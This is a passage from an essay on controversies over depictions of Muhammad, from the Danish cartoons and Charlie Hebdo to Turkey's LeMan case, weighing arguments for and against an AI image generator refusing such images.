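The drawings alone probably did not cause the violence. More than four months passed between their publication and the attack in Damascus. When the Egyptian newspaper *El Fagr* printed six of the cartoons on 17 October 2005, during Ramadan, with an article condemning them, neither the government nor religious leaders protested. A few days after publishing the cartoons, *Jyllands-Posten* also printed several pictures of Muhammad, all bought legally in Muslim countries, and hardly anybody noticed.

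In early February 2006 the editor of the Jordanian weekly *Shihan*, Jihad Momani, printed three of the cartoons and asked whether they harmed Islam more than footage of a hostage-taker cutting his victim's throat. His publisher fired him and the authorities arrested him. *El Fagr* had printed some of the same cartoons less than four months earlier without getting into trouble. The two publications of the cartoons differed in tone as well as date, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the political climate mattered a great deal.

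Klausen interviewed Middle Eastern politicians, European Muslim leaders, the Danish editors and cartoonists, and one of the imams. She concluded that people with something to gain had orchestrated the reaction, first those with an interest in elections in Denmark and Egypt, and later extremists who wanted to destabilise governments in countries such as Pakistan, Lebanon, Libya and Nigeria. She said Egypt took the matter to the United Nations because the cartoons let its officials accuse the West of abusing human rights too, at a time when Washington was pressing Cairo to become more democratic and parliamentary elections were approaching (Harvard University, 2009).

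*The Book That Shook Yale*, a Middle East Forum review of Klausen's book, calls the protest movement fragmented and uncoordinated. Danish mosque activists wanted a legal remedy, Arab governments wanted Western pressure to ease, and radicals wanted to bring down governments allied with the West. *Simple Cartoons, Complicated Responses*, another Middle East Forum review of the book, describes the campaigns as coming "in fits and starts", without coordination. "Orchestrated" is therefore misleading if it suggests that one party directed the protests. In Klausen's account, the Egyptian government and the extremists were enemies, and each used the cartoons against the other's interests.

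More seriously, the organisers' role explains when and where people protested better than why so many wanted to. The Copenhagen march took place two months before the imams left for Cairo. In a Pew Research Center poll in spring 2006, large majorities in Jordan, Egypt, Indonesia and Turkey blamed the conflict on Western disrespect for Islam. Governments may have encouraged that opinion, and Pew did not ask whether people objected to the depiction itself or to the mockery, but the anger seems to have been real. Even an organiser could be sincere. Ahmed Akkari, the imams' spokesman, said in 2013 that the tour had been wrong, but that at the time he had been convinced he was fighting for his faith.

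The anthropologist Saba Mahmood argued in 2009 that Europeans had misunderstood why the Danish cartoons hurt many Muslims. In her view, many devout Muslims model their lives on Muhammad and feel close to him, so they felt an attack on him as a personal injury more than as a violation of religious law. If she is right, many of the protesters objected more to the insult than to the depiction, which would also help explain why few people minded the pictures of Muhammad from Muslim countries.

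Another anthropologist, Peter Hervik, puts more weight on conditions in Denmark. He points to years of hostile press coverage of Muslims and to a government that had restricted immigration and abolished its Board for Ethnic Equality. He thinks that, after this, Danish Muslims saw the drawings as further proof that their neighbours considered them all terrorists. The ambassadors' letter supports his view, since most of its complaints were not about the drawings.

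A newspaper rule against mocking prophets would have kept out Westergaard's cartoon and met the objection to insult. *Jyllands-Posten* had applied something close to such a rule for Christians in 2003, when it turned down cartoons of Jesus that readers might find offensive. This became public in 2006 and strengthened the objection to how Muslims were treated. A rule covering both religions would at least have answered the charge of a double standard, but no rule about pictures could have answered the complaints about the radio station and the politicians. Nor could the newspaper have stopped others from bringing a picture with a pig's snout into the dispute. Similarly, an AI company that refused every request for such pictures might still be blamed for one that somebody made with another tool.

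Editors elsewhere also had to consider the risk of violence, regardless of whether the objections were right. Most American newspapers described the cartoons without printing them. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Cartoons that Shook the World*, a review of Klausen's book, says that editors weighed free speech against public safety and feared further bloodshed. In 2009 Yale University Press removed the cartoons from Klausen's book because it feared for its staff. It also removed older pictures, including an Ottoman print and Gustave Doré's illustration of Muhammad in Dante's hell. A publisher worried about an attack has little reason to distinguish devotional images from mocking ones, because it is guessing what the most dangerous reader might do.

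The affair also changed diplomacy. The Washington Examiner's *Prophet Disarmed* praises Klausen's history but takes a harsher view of the consequences. It describes a lobbying effort, led by governments with little respect for democratic freedoms, to narrow the meaning of free expression so that nobody could "defame" Islam.

### Charlie Hebdo in court and under attack

*Charlie Hebdo*, a French satirical weekly, reprinted the Danish cartoons in February 2006. It added a cover by its own cartoonist Cabu showing Muhammad with his head in his hands, complaining that it is hard to be loved by idiots, under a headline describing him as overwhelmed by fundamentalists. The Grand Mosque of Paris and the Union of Islamic Organisations of France took the magazine to court, and the Muslim World League joined them. Because French law does not punish blasphemy, they had to argue that the magazine had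 insulted a group of people because of their religion, rather than that drawing or mocking the Prophet was itself an offence.

In March 2007 a Paris court acquitted the editor, Philippe Val. The judges found that the cover attacked fundamentalists, whom the headline named, and not Muslims in general. They found the drawing of the bomb in the turban harder to judge because, taken alone, it could suggest that terrorism was part of Islam and so offend all Muslims. But the magazine had printed it in an issue about the controversy, as part of a public debate, and the judges found no intent to offend Muslims as a whole. An appeal court upheld the acquittal in 2008.

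The judges relied on the surrounding pages, but an image generator usually has no such context. Unless the request gave a purpose, the system would have to assess the bomb in the turban in isolation. The Paris court thought the drawing was most likely to be unlawful when viewed that way.

In November 2011 *Charlie Hebdo* announced an issue called "Charia Hebdo", with Muhammad as its guest editor. The cover showed him promising a hundred lashes to anyone who did not die laughing. Arsonists burned the magazine's offices just before the issue went on sale. The next year, during protests against the American film *Innocence of Muslims*, the magazine printed caricatures of Muhammad naked. France closed its embassies and schools in about twenty countries for a day as a precaution.

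On 7 January 2015 the brothers Saïd and Chérif Kouachi entered the magazine's offices with rifles and killed 12 people, including Cabu and the editor, Stéphane Charbonnier, known as Charb. Witnesses heard them shout that they had avenged the Prophet. One of the dead, the police officer Ahmed Merabet, was Muslim. Two days later an associate of the brothers, Amedy Coulibaly, murdered four Jewish men in a kosher supermarket. Refusing to draw Muhammad would have removed the Kouachis' stated reason for their attack, but the supermarket attack shows that the group did not choose its victims only for their pictures.

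The following week's cover was much gentler than earlier ones, so the reactions to it help show what people objected to. Muhammad sheds a tear and holds a sign reading "Je suis Charlie", under the words "All is forgiven". Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta still called it an unjustified provocation. The main French Muslim organisations asked believers to stay calm. In Niger, protesters burned dozens of churches, and at least ten people died. Readers could find the drawing sympathetic, but those who objected to every depiction had the same grounds as before, and those who remembered the naked caricatures could hardly look at it without thinking of them.

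A few weeks later, the polling company ComRes surveyed 1,000 British Muslims for the BBC. Seventy-eight per cent said it deeply offended them when someone published images depicting the Prophet. This may not show wide support for the objection to all depictions, although the question covered them all, because most respondents were probably thinking of *Charlie Hebdo* and ComRes did not show them examples such as Persian miniatures. Sixty-eight per cent agreed that violence against people who publish such images can never be justified, and 24 per cent disagreed.

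In France, critics of how the cartoons treated Muhammad argued that mocking a poor minority's prophet is different from mocking the Pope. When PEN America, a writers' organisation, gave Charlie Hebdo an award for courage in 2015, six novelists withdrew as hosts of the ceremony, and more than 200 writers eventually signed a letter of protest. They believed the drawings humiliated people who already had little standing in French society, but did not object to depictions of Muhammad as such. Critics also pointed out that in 2008 the magazine had dismissed the cartoonist Siné over a column that its editor considered antisemitic.

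The sociologists Jean-François Mignot and Céline Goffette tested part of this charge by counting covers. Of the 523 that the magazine published from 2005 to early 2015, 38 dealt mainly with religion, and only seven of those mainly with Islam. Christianity was the target three times as often. This is good evidence against the idea that the magazine was obsessed with Muslims, but it doesn't answer the novelists' objection that the same joke hurts people more when they are already disadvantaged. An image company that either allowed or refused mockery of every religion could also show that it was consistent, but some people would still think consistency unfair.

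### The killing of Samuel Paty

On 1 September 2020, the day before alleged accomplices in the 2015 attacks went on trial, *Charlie Hebdo* announced that it was reprinting the Danish cartoons and Cabu's cover. On 25 September a man from Pakistan attacked two people with a meat cleaver outside the magazine's former offices. He did not know that the magazine had moved. His victims, who survived, worked for a television production company.

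In early October Samuel Paty, who taught history and geography at a secondary school in Conflans-Sainte-Honorine, near Paris, gave a lesson on freedom of expression. He showed his pupils two of the magazine's caricatures and told those who expected to be shocked that they could look away or step outside for a moment. A 13-year-old girl who had not been in the class then told her father that Paty had ordered the Muslim pupils to identify themselves and leave. Her father repeated the story in online videos, named the teacher and the school, and campaigned for Paty's dismissal with the help of an Islamist activist, Abdelhakim Sefrioui. Abdoullakh Anzorov, an 18-year-old refugee of Chechen origin who lived about 80 kilometres away, saw the campaign online. On 16 October he paid pupils to point Paty out and then beheaded him. Police shot Anzorov dead. In December 2024 a Paris court convicted eight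 adults, including the father and Sefrioui, and some of them appealed.

Paty offered to let pupils avoid a picture they might find offensive, but the public heard a false story that he had expelled Muslims from the classroom. Erika López Prater made much the same offer at Hamline and was also accused of excluding Muslims. Letting people avoid an image helps those who object to seeing it, but the offer also singles them out, which people can resent or lie about.

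If Paty had left out the caricatures, he would have satisfied the objections to depiction and to insult, and the girl would have had no lesson to build her story on. But that doesn't make the caricatures the cause of his death, since other teachers had used them for years. A false accusation that named Paty led Anzorov to him. A rule about images would not have covered that accusation, although a platform's rules on harassment might have.

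President Emmanuel Macron promised at Paty's memorial that France would not give up caricatures. Protesters in several Muslim-majority countries burned his portrait, and shops in Kuwait and Qatar took French products off their shelves. Some critics abroad were also angry about his plans to tighten control of mosques and Muslim associations in France, so this boycott, like the Danish one, was about policy as well as drawings.

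### LeMan and the question of who is in the picture

In Denmark and France, everyone agreed that most of the disputed drawings showed the Prophet, but in Turkey the satirical weekly *LeMan* denied that its drawing did.

The drawing, by Doğan Pehlevan, appeared in the issue of 26 June 2025. Two winged men float above burning buildings and flying rockets. Index on Censorship's *Turkey’s crackdown on cartoonists is no laughing matter* (2025) describes one with a beard and a Muslim skullcap and the other in a top hat like those of some ultra-Orthodox Jews. They wish each other peace in Arabic and Hebrew and introduce themselves as Muhammad and Musa, the Turkish form of Moses.

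Four days after the issue came out, the drawing spread on social media. Rahn (2025), in *Turkey detains cartoonist over Muhammad caricature*, reports that the interior minister called it vile and shared a video of police handcuffing the cartoonist. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called it a "vile provocation", according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkish cartoonist jailed pending trial over drawing accused of insulting prophet* (2025). Bianet's *Six LeMan magazine staff indicted over Muhammad Moses cartoon* reports that a crowd gathered at the magazine's office in Istanbul, chanted for sharia, threw stones and tried to force its way in. Police raided the office that evening and detained staff, according to Committee to Protect Journalists' *Satirical Turkish weekly LeMan targeted over ‘Muhammad’ cartoon* (2025). A court ordered the issue seized and blocked the magazine's website nationwide.

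*LeMan* apologised to readers who felt hurt but insisted that they had misunderstood the cartoon. The magazine said its Muhammad was a Muslim killed by Israeli bombs, and that more than 200 million people share the name. Its editor-in-chief, Tuncay Akgün, said of drawing the Prophet, "We would never take such a risk," according to The Times of Israel's *Turkey arrests cartoonists as protesters attack magazine over ‘Muhammad’ drawing*. Pehlevan told the court that he had used common names to stand for Muslims and Jews, and that the cartoon showed that two people who died in a war could be brothers before God, according to Altunok's *Court rules for release of cartoonist Doğan Pehlevan in LeMan case*.

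Both men are dressed like present-day believers, which supports the magazine's claim that they are not the prophets. But many people will think of the prophets when they see a Muhammad and a Moses meeting in the sky with wings on their backs, and a careful editor might have foreseen this.

With no agreed likeness to check the drawing against, it is hard to say who should decide whether it shows the Prophet. If the artist decides, anyone can draw the Prophet and claim that he is a neighbour, but if offended viewers decide, no cartoonist can safely name a character Muhammad, one of the most common names in the world. In Turkey, ministers announced that the drawing showed the Prophet before any court had heard the defence. An official statement quoted in The European Conservative's *Turkey’s ‘Mohammed-Moses’ Incident* condemns both caricatures of the Prophet and any attempt to represent him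 visually, so it combines the objections to insult and to depiction. The objection to how Muslims are treated has less force in Turkey, where they are the great majority, than in Denmark or France, though religious Turks remember secular governments that kept women in headscarves out of universities.

A rule against depicting Muhammad would not have prevented any of this, because the editors believed they were obeying one. An image generator could face the same difficulty if a user asked for a picture of two dead men named Muhammad and Musa greeting each other above a bombed city. Refusing every request that includes the name Muhammad would also block birthday cards for millions of boys. If the decision depended on the user's purpose, the generator would probably accept the request and produce a picture very like the one that led to the riot.

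The Turkish court may never decide who is in the drawing. Prosecutors first investigated an insult to religious values, which carries up to a year in prison. They then charged six staff members with inciting the public to hatred, a more serious offence, and asked for up to four and a half years, or seven and a half for Pehlevan, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish prosecutor seeks prison sentences for LeMan staff over controversial cartoon*. They cited a 2024 post about Islam to justify the longer term. They also opened an inquiry into the publisher's finances and possible foreign links, Daily Sabah reports. Incitement depends on how a publication affects relations between groups, so the judge could acquit even if he thought the men were prophets. Pehlevan's lawyer, Kerem Altıparmak, argued at the first hearing that the file contained no evidence of incitement.

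By then four of the defendants had spent almost three months in jail. Pehlevan was in custody for more than four months. At the second hearing, in May 2026, Muhammet Hasan Medineli asked to join the case as a complainant and demanded the full punishment. Pelek reports in *Man who sought complainant status in Charlie Hebdo trial* that the court refused because the alleged offence had not harmed him directly. Medineli had made the same request in an earlier trial of Turkish columnists connected with *Charlie Hebdo*. The ruling concerned only whether he could join the case, but it left a believer who felt wronged by the drawing with no formal part in judging it.

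On 6 October 2026 another court gave Pehlevan a suspended sentence of 11 months and 20 days for insulting the president in posts on X. He denies that the account is his, and his lawyers argued that nobody had shown it was, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *LeMan cartoonist gets suspended sentence for insulting Erdoğan* (2026). Although the conviction has nothing to do with the Prophet, it fits the suspicion of Index on Censorship, a free speech organisation, that the government was using the cartoon as a pretext to act against a magazine that had annoyed it for years.

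The cartoon trial has made little progress. Akgün was in France when the arrests began, and the court is still waiting for the paperwork it needs to take his statement abroad. soL Haber's *LeMan davası 2 Şubat’a ertelendi* (2026) reports that Medineli tried to sit with the complainants at the third hearing, on 13 October, and the judge had him removed. The court then adjourned until 2 February 2027, according to Cartooning for Peace's *Alerte Turquie* (2026). One protester, Alper Kaan Aykut, is also on trial over a speech he gave at the demonstration against the magazine, and supporters gathered outside the courthouse for his hearing in November, according to Kaya's *Leman protestosuna katıldığı için yargılanıyor! Çağlayan Adliyesi'nde Müslümanlardan büyük destek* (2026). The judge in his case wants to hear from a police officer who was on duty that day, and has set the next hearing for 26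 March 2027.

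## The case for refusing such images everywhere

*LeMan*'s editor said that his magazine would never risk drawing the Prophet, and a company could adopt the same rule for its image generator. Some companies already refuse such requests. A company might refuse because it thinks that making the pictures wrongs Muslims, or only because it fears that somebody will die over them, and a person can accept either reason without the other.

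Al-Azhar and MUI derive their bans from Islamic sources, which a company with customers of every religion can hardly treat as binding. The anthropologists Saba Mahmood and Talal Asad and the sociologist Tariq Modood, who all wrote about the Danish cartoons, offer reasons that non-Muslims could accept. However, none of them argued for banning every picture of Muhammad, so their arguments may not justify a rule that broad.

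### An injury to a relationship

Mahmood was doing fieldwork in Cairo in February 2008, when Danish newspapers reprinted Westergaard's cartoon. A man in his sixties told her he would have felt less wounded if the cartoon had ridiculed his own parents. Earlier, a young British Muslim who disliked the rioting had told her that secular friends, many of them from Pakistan and Bangladesh, could not understand why anybody felt hurt.

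In *Religious Reason and Secular Affect*, Mahmood (2009) traces this sense of personal injury to the way devout Muslims live. They try to dress, eat, sleep and speak as Muhammad did, more because they want to become like him than because he commanded it. Mahmood calls the resulting bond *schesis*, a Greek word Aristotle used for how one thing relates to another. Later commentators applied it to pairs such as parent and child, or two lovers. In her view, the cartoons injured this bond, "a structure of affect, a habitus, that feels wounded".

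In April 2006, two months after the attacks on the embassies, Prince Ghazi bin Muhammad of Jordan's *The Prophet Muhammad* (2006) retold stories that many Muslims learn as children about the man to whom believers feel so close. A man in Medina dumped his rubbish in Muhammad's path every day. Muhammad stopped his followers from reacting, and when the man fell ill, Muhammad went to ask after his health. When Muhammad took Mecca, whose leaders had tortured and killed his followers, he let its people go without a reproach. On the way there, he had posted a companion to guard a dog and her newborn litter until the army had passed. To somebody who grew up with these stories, a drawing of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban is a lie about a person they know well.

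IslamiCity's *Condemning the Condemnation* quotes a hadith in which Muhammad says that nobody truly believes until he is dearer to them than their parents and children. The man in Cairo may have had this hadith in mind. IslamiCity concludes that anger at an insult to someone you love is natural and personal, and has little to do with theories of free speech. Ghazi's story about the rubbish suggests that a good Muslim should bear the insult patiently, but the victim's patience would not excuse the person who dumped the rubbish.

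Mahmood thinks a particular theory of signs underlies the objection that a drawing is only ink and that Muslims who feel wounded by it are confusing a picture with a person. In this theory, a symbol has only a conventional link to what it stands for. She traces the theory partly to Protestant Christianity, whose missionaries tried to teach it to people who treated objects as sacred. Modern secular people have inherited it and take it for common sense, but they do not always live by it. Most of them would be upset to see a stranger spit on a photograph of their dead mother, even though the photograph is only paper.

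Asad questions the secular idea of harm by looking at what liberal law already forbids. People in liberal societies may not freely publish other people's novels, trade secrets or indecent pictures. He argues that these limits reflect an idea of the person as an owner, above all of a body and property. An author can sometimes sue a publisher who distorts her book, but a believer has no such claim against a cartoonist who distorts the figure of the Prophet. Asad's point is that secular law also selects which injuries count, though he doesn't treat the two cases as identical.

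An image company that refuses to draw a film studio's cartoon mouse because the studio owns the character already restricts pictures for the sake of people other than its users, so it would be awkward for it to argue that only its users' wishes count. It could answer that copyright is different because a court can identify the owner, estimate the loss and say when the right expires. Nobody owns Muhammad, and Muslims disagree about whether anyone may draw him.

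Mahmood's argument gives a company little reason to refuse a respectful portrait. A Shi'i family with a picture of Muhammad on the wall also loves him, and nothing in her account implies that the picture damages the family's bond with him.

She also warns Muslims against taking this injury to court. Judges would have to translate it into terms such as public order, which she thinks favour whatever the majority holds sacred. She puts more hope in a change in the majority's sensibilities. Her warning is about courts, and a company that declined to draw caricatures out of consideration for Muslims might be part of such a change. A filter that blocked a name without explanation would do little to bring it about, because users would not learn why anybody minds.

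### Mockery as racism

In *The liberal dilemma*, Modood considers the Danish cartoons in light of the position of Muslims in Europe. He argues that a drawing of Muhammad as a terrorist is a comment on Muslims, just as a drawing of Moses as a crooked financier would be a comment on Jews in general. He therefore calls the cartoons racist. He also thinks people reacted so strongly because the cartoons condensed a wider experience of poverty, police surveillance and contempt into a few humiliating pictures.

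Critics such as the legal scholar András Sajó, whom Mahmood quotes, object that people choose their religion but not their skin colour, so mocking a religion cannot be racism. Modood points to Jews, a religious group whose persecution is many Europeans' main example of racism. Choice also matters less than Sajó suggests, because prejudice often ignores what people believe. For example, an employer may throw away an application from a man named Muhammad without knowing whether he practises Islam.

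Modood says none of this means the state should ban the cartoons. He would allow legal intervention in some cases, such as a serious risk of incitement to hatred. Otherwise he relies on people and institutions to refrain from what is "legal but unacceptable", and on public criticism when they do not. He notes that this is mostly how Britain got rid of golliwog trademarks and the *Black and White Minstrel Show*, a television programme with singers in blackface. *De Profundis*, a Butterflies and Wheels blog post critical of him, quotes his broader claim that people who share a political space must limit how far they criticise one another's fundamental beliefs.

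Modood's argument fits a company's refusal better than a law, because an image company is one of the institutions that could refrain. But it does not extend to refusing every depiction. He thought that ordinary illustrations for Bluitgen's children's book would have been distasteful to many Muslims, but that the cartoons were "in an entirely different league of offence". His argument is also strong where Muslims are a minority, as in Copenhagen, and much weaker in Lahore, although a caricature made in Lahore can reach Copenhagen in seconds.

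### The argument from safety

Someone who sees nothing wrong with the cartoons can still want companies to refuse to generate similar images. A user who cannot get a picture of Muhammad from an image generator loses very little, since he can draw one, find one online or do without. If the picture sets off a riot, people may die, probably people who had nothing to do with it. Because that harm is so much greater than the user's loss, even a small chance of violence could justify refusing.

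Yale University Press reasoned this way when it removed the pictures of Muhammad from Klausen's book in 2009. At its request, the university had consulted about two dozen people, including counterterrorism officials, diplomats and scholars of Islam. Ibrahim Gambari, the most senior Muslim official at the United Nations, warned, "You can count on violence if any illustration of the Prophet is published." In its public statement, the press cited a car bombing outside the Danish embassy in Islamabad that had killed eight people the year before and that Al-Qaeda had called revenge for the drawings. John Donatich, the director of the press, thought readers would lose little because they could find the cartoons online and an author could describe them in words. He said he had never hesitated over a controversial book before, but "when it came between that and blood on my hands, there was no question",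 according to The New York Times' *Yale Press Bans Images of Muhammad in New Book*.

The forecast was probably too confident. Gambari's warning covered any illustration, yet Yale had already published books with pictures of Muhammad. The religion scholar Reza Aslan, who withdrew his endorsement of Klausen's book in protest, had shown the Danish cartoons at lectures without trouble. FIRE's *Yale University*, a case file by an American free speech group, complains that the consultants received the cartoons out of context. They were therefore judging the drawings more than the scholarly book that would have contained them. According to FIRE, a Duke professor printed images of Muhammad in a book in November 2009, and another book followed in March 2010. Neither is known to have caused a riot. Both had few readers, so they are weak evidence about a product that makes billions of pictures a week,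 but Klausen's book would have had few readers too.

The safety argument also depends on how many deaths a refusal prevents, which may be far fewer than the deaths a picture could cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mocking picture has a one in a million chance of starting a riot that kills ten people, and that nine out of ten users whom the company refuses get the same picture elsewhere. A million refusals would then save one life on average, which might still justify the inconvenience to users. The same calculation could come out the other way for a copy of a Persian miniature, because the chance of a riot is surely much lower and a teacher has a better reason to want the picture.

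### The campaign at the United Nations

Governments have tried to write such a worldwide rule. In 1999 Pakistan, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC), a bloc of mostly Muslim-majority states, asked the UN Commission on Human Rights to condemn the defamation of Islam. After objections, the text became a resolution on the "defamation of religions", and the OIC brought a version every year. From 2005 a version also went to the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The non-binding resolutions urged governments to protect people from hatred, discrimination and intimidation resulting from the defamation of religions, according to Middle East Forum's *U.N. assembly again votes against defaming religion*, a reposted news report.

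The General Assembly voted as follows:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 101 | 53 | 20 |
| 2006 | 111 | 54 | 18 |
| 2007 | 108 | 51 | 25 |
| 2008 | 86 | 53 | 42 |
| 2009 | 80 | 61 | 42 |
| 2010 | 79 | 67 | 40 |

The campaign for UN resolutions against "defamation of religions" began before the cartoons, but its support peaked in 2006, the year of the embassy attacks, when 111 states voted in favour, according to IRLA's *UN Vote Shows Waning Support for Limits on Religious Speech* (2009). Support fell most sharply in 2008, when most of the lost votes seem to have become abstentions. Opposition then grew. Mexico, Chile, Panama and Uruguay voted no for the first time in 2009, and Argentina joined them in 2010, according to *Support for 'defamation of religion' continues to decline* (2010) by ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva. Barbados switched from yes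 in 2009 to no in 2010. Support did not come only from Muslim states, since China, Russia and Cuba still voted in favour in 2010, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Combating defamation of religions* (2010).

In the smaller Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission in 2006, the vote on "defamation of religions" narrowed from 23–11 in 2009 to 20–17 in 2010, according to USCIRF (2010), a US government commission on religious freedom. In 2011 the OIC dropped the phrase and agreed to a resolution about intolerance against people because of their religion.

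Opponents argued that human rights protect individuals, not religions or ideas, and that "defamation" was so vague that any government could decide what it covered. They also feared that a UN resolution would lend authority to blasphemy laws in countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Egypt, where, according to USCIRF, officials routinely used such laws against religious minorities and dissidents. In 2010 the OIC replaced "defamation" with "vilification" in most of the text and added a mention of hostility to Jews and Christians, but ISHR reports that most states still had the same concerns. OIC members replied that insults to a religion also hurt its followers, which is close to Modood's argument. The UN's experts on racism and religious freedom answered that existing law on incitement already dealt with the serious cases.

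A company's refusal avoids some of this criticism, because a company cannot imprison anyone for blasphemy. A ban on all pictures of Muhammad is also less vague than a ban on defaming him, since a reviewer does not have to decide whether a picture is insulting. But a company that refused every depiction would go further than the OIC asked governments to go, because the OIC's text was aimed at defamation and would not obviously have covered a Persian miniature.

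### Objections and replies

Critics of Yale most often complained that it had rewarded threats. The American Association of University Professors protested that the press was "anticipating them and making or recommending concessions beforehand", as quoted in Middle East Forum's *Yale Press Runs Scared*. PEN American Center's *PEN presses Yale to restore images to book on cartoon controversy* (2009) reports that the writers' organisation also asked the university to reconsider and called the decision out of character. If violence gets pictures withdrawn when polite requests fail, other groups have a reason to use it.

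Defenders can reply that a company refusing such images out of respect is not giving in to anyone. This is a fair reply, but Yale could not make it, because its statement said that it would never have removed the pictures for offending people and had acted only because violence was likely. Peaceful Muslims who disliked the pictures could conclude that their objections counted for nothing. An image company would do better to give respect as its reason, and could make that believable by showing similar respect to groups that have never threatened anybody. Where the danger is real, though, a company that allows the images rather than give in to threats mostly risks other people's lives, such as those of churchgoers in northern Nigeria.

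Another objection is that refusal imposes one reading of Islam on Muslims who paint or own pictures of the Prophet. A defender might reply that refusing the images does less harm than making them. Sistani permits respectful portraits but requires nobody to have one, so a Shi'i user who is refused has not sinned, whereas a strict Sunni believes that making the picture is a grave wrong. But this reasoning always favours whoever forbids the most. Al-Azhar's ban also covers Ali and Husayn, and scholars who forbid pictures of any living being would have the company stop drawing people and animals altogether. Since the company will not do that, it has to choose which Muslims to follow.

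Refusing everything also treats scholarship like mockery. Klausen reluctantly accepted the loss of the cartoons, but she thought Yale went too far in removing the historical pictures, which had caused no controversy. Strict rules can also hinder discussion of the cartoons. Jordan's king called vilifying the Prophet a crime that free expression could not excuse, according to the Royal Court's *King strongly condemns cartoons vilifying Prophet Mohammad* (2006). *In Jordan, concerns about two editors* (2006), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that the authorities then prosecuted Jihad Momani, who had printed cartoons beside a question about Muslim violence, and a second editor, Hashem al-Khalidi. The best defence of a rule without exceptions is that anyone can type "for my art history class" in front of a request for a caricature, and an image generator cannot check whether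 it is true. That defence depends on the claim that the generator cannot tell a faithful copy from a caricature by looking at it.

A company that protects Muslims' feelings about Muhammad seems to owe other religions the same protection. Many Muslims agree. The king's statement covered other prophets and religions, and Minhaj-ul-Quran's *Declaration on behalf of Muslim Religious Leaders* calls for a UN declaration against insulting Muhammad, Jesus, Moses or any other revered prophet. A ban on depiction is harder to extend to other religions than a ban on insults. Al-Azhar also forbids pictures of Jesus, who is a prophet in Islam, but Christians have filled their churches with them. A company that refused to draw any prophet would have to refuse Christians nativity scenes. It could instead follow each community's rule for its own holy figures, but it would then have to listen to Sikhs who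 ask for equal treatment and decide who speaks for each community.

### The five requests under this rule

A company that refused every depiction of Muhammad would turn down the first four requests. The arguments for doing so apply to them very unevenly:

| Request | Injury | Racism | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Copy of a miniature, Minnesota | No | No | Weak |
| B. Veiled devotional portrait, Isfahan | No | No | Weak |
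| C. Caricature, Danish magazine | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| D. Same caricature, Lahore | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| E. Portrait of a Sikh Guru | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

The rule works best for the caricatures. The Danish magazine can hire a cartoonist instead, and the student in Lahore may be better off without a picture that could lead to a charge of blasphemy, which carries the death penalty in Pakistan. The company would still draw the Sikh Guru unless it extended the rule to other religions.

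If the company refused request A, the teacher would lose little in practice, because she can probably find a scan of the original. But the company would be telling her that a picture a Muslim artist made for a Muslim court breaks its rules on offensive content. Hamline's administrators made much the same judgement about López Prater's class and later had to take back the word "Islamophobic".

Refusing Request B is even harder to justify. The family in Isfahan wants the portrait because of the attachment that Mahmood and Prince Ghazi describe, Sistani's ruling would allow it, and no stranger need see it. The company would have to hold that Al-Azhar's ban also binds Shi'a, or admit that it is refusing because a rule without exceptions is easier to run.

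## The case for allowing such images everywhere

A company that allowed these depictions everywhere would draw the veiled portrait for the family in Isfahan and the mocking caricature for the Danish magazine. It would apply the same rules to Muhammad as to Napoleon or the Pope, so it would still refuse pornography, or a picture urging people to attack a mosque. People can hold this view without liking the caricatures. Ronald Dworkin and Robert Post, two legal scholars who defended the right to publish the Danish cartoons, accepted that an editor could be right to leave them out.

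### Respect and submission

Flemming Rose, who commissioned the cartoons for *Jyllands-Posten*, takes off his shoes when he visits a mosque, because he is a guest there. But in *Cartoons were necessary*, he argues that a believer who wants outsiders to observe his taboo in public "is not asking for my respect, but for my submission". Rose had been a correspondent in the Soviet Union, where the state accused dissident writers of anti-Soviet propaganda. He concluded that people in power will use a ban on insults against their critics, and that giving in once brings further demands.

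Rose accepts that editors reject some material. His newspaper would probably turn down pornography and graphic pictures of corpses, and he calls that editing. He objects when people hold back out of fear, like the Danish comedian who said he would urinate on a Bible on camera but would not dare do the same to a Quran. By this test, a company that declined to draw any religious caricatures as a matter of taste would be editing, but Rose's complaint would apply to one that mocked Jesus on request and refused to mock Muhammad out of fear.

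Rose also thinks satire can be a way of including people. Danes make fun of their queen, their prime minister and the head of their church, and in *Why I Published the Muhammad Cartoons*, Rose (2006) says that mocking a Muslim figure in the same way showed Muslims they were no longer strangers. He responds to the charge that the newspaper spared Christians by saying that it had published Westergaard's drawing of Jesus on the cross with dollar notes in his eyes. He had not changed his mind nine years later, when he wrote *Why I Published Cartoons of Muhammad and Don't Regret It* (2015).

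Rose's first argument works well if the ban on depicting Muhammad binds only Muslims. Brookings' *A Caricature of Respect* takes that view, and compares applying the ban to non-Muslims with ordering them to eat halal food. A Muslim who agrees loses nothing directly when a company lets its image generator depict Muhammad. He doesn't have to make the images or look at them, since the generator shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. A newspaper on a kiosk is harder to avoid. He may still see the picture if the user posts it, but then he can complain about the user or the platform.

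People who hold the ban as a norm for everyone will not accept this. The comparison with food is also much weaker against the objection to insult than against the objection to depiction, because eating pork is not a comment on Muslims, whereas the cartoon of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban arguably was.

### Ridicule and democratic government

Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued in *The Right to Ridicule* (The New York Review of Books, March 2006) that a law is legitimate only if a democratic process produced it, and that the process is not democratic if the government has stopped anyone from saying what the law should be. He thought this freedom had to include ridicule, because a joke rewritten as a polite argument no longer means the same thing. He concluded that nobody in a democracy can have a right not to be insulted.

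Dworkin argued that people who must obey a law they oppose can be expected to accept it only if they were free to argue against it. He applied this to a law that many Muslims would want, one that stops the police from singling out people who look Muslim. In his view, its opponents must be free to argue against it even with a cartoon claiming that Islam is committed to terrorism, an opinion he thought misguided. He agreed with Muslims who called it hypocritical for European countries to protect the Muhammad cartoons while punishing Holocaust denial, but his remedy was to repeal the laws on denial.

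The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that a hate speech ban with enough safeguards takes hardly any legitimacy away from other laws, and that the gain clearly outweighs that loss. He would limit such bans to questions that society has settled, such as race, and leave current controversies open. Even by Waldron's test, the Danish cartoons might be lawful, because people were still arguing about religion and terrorism when the cartoons appeared.

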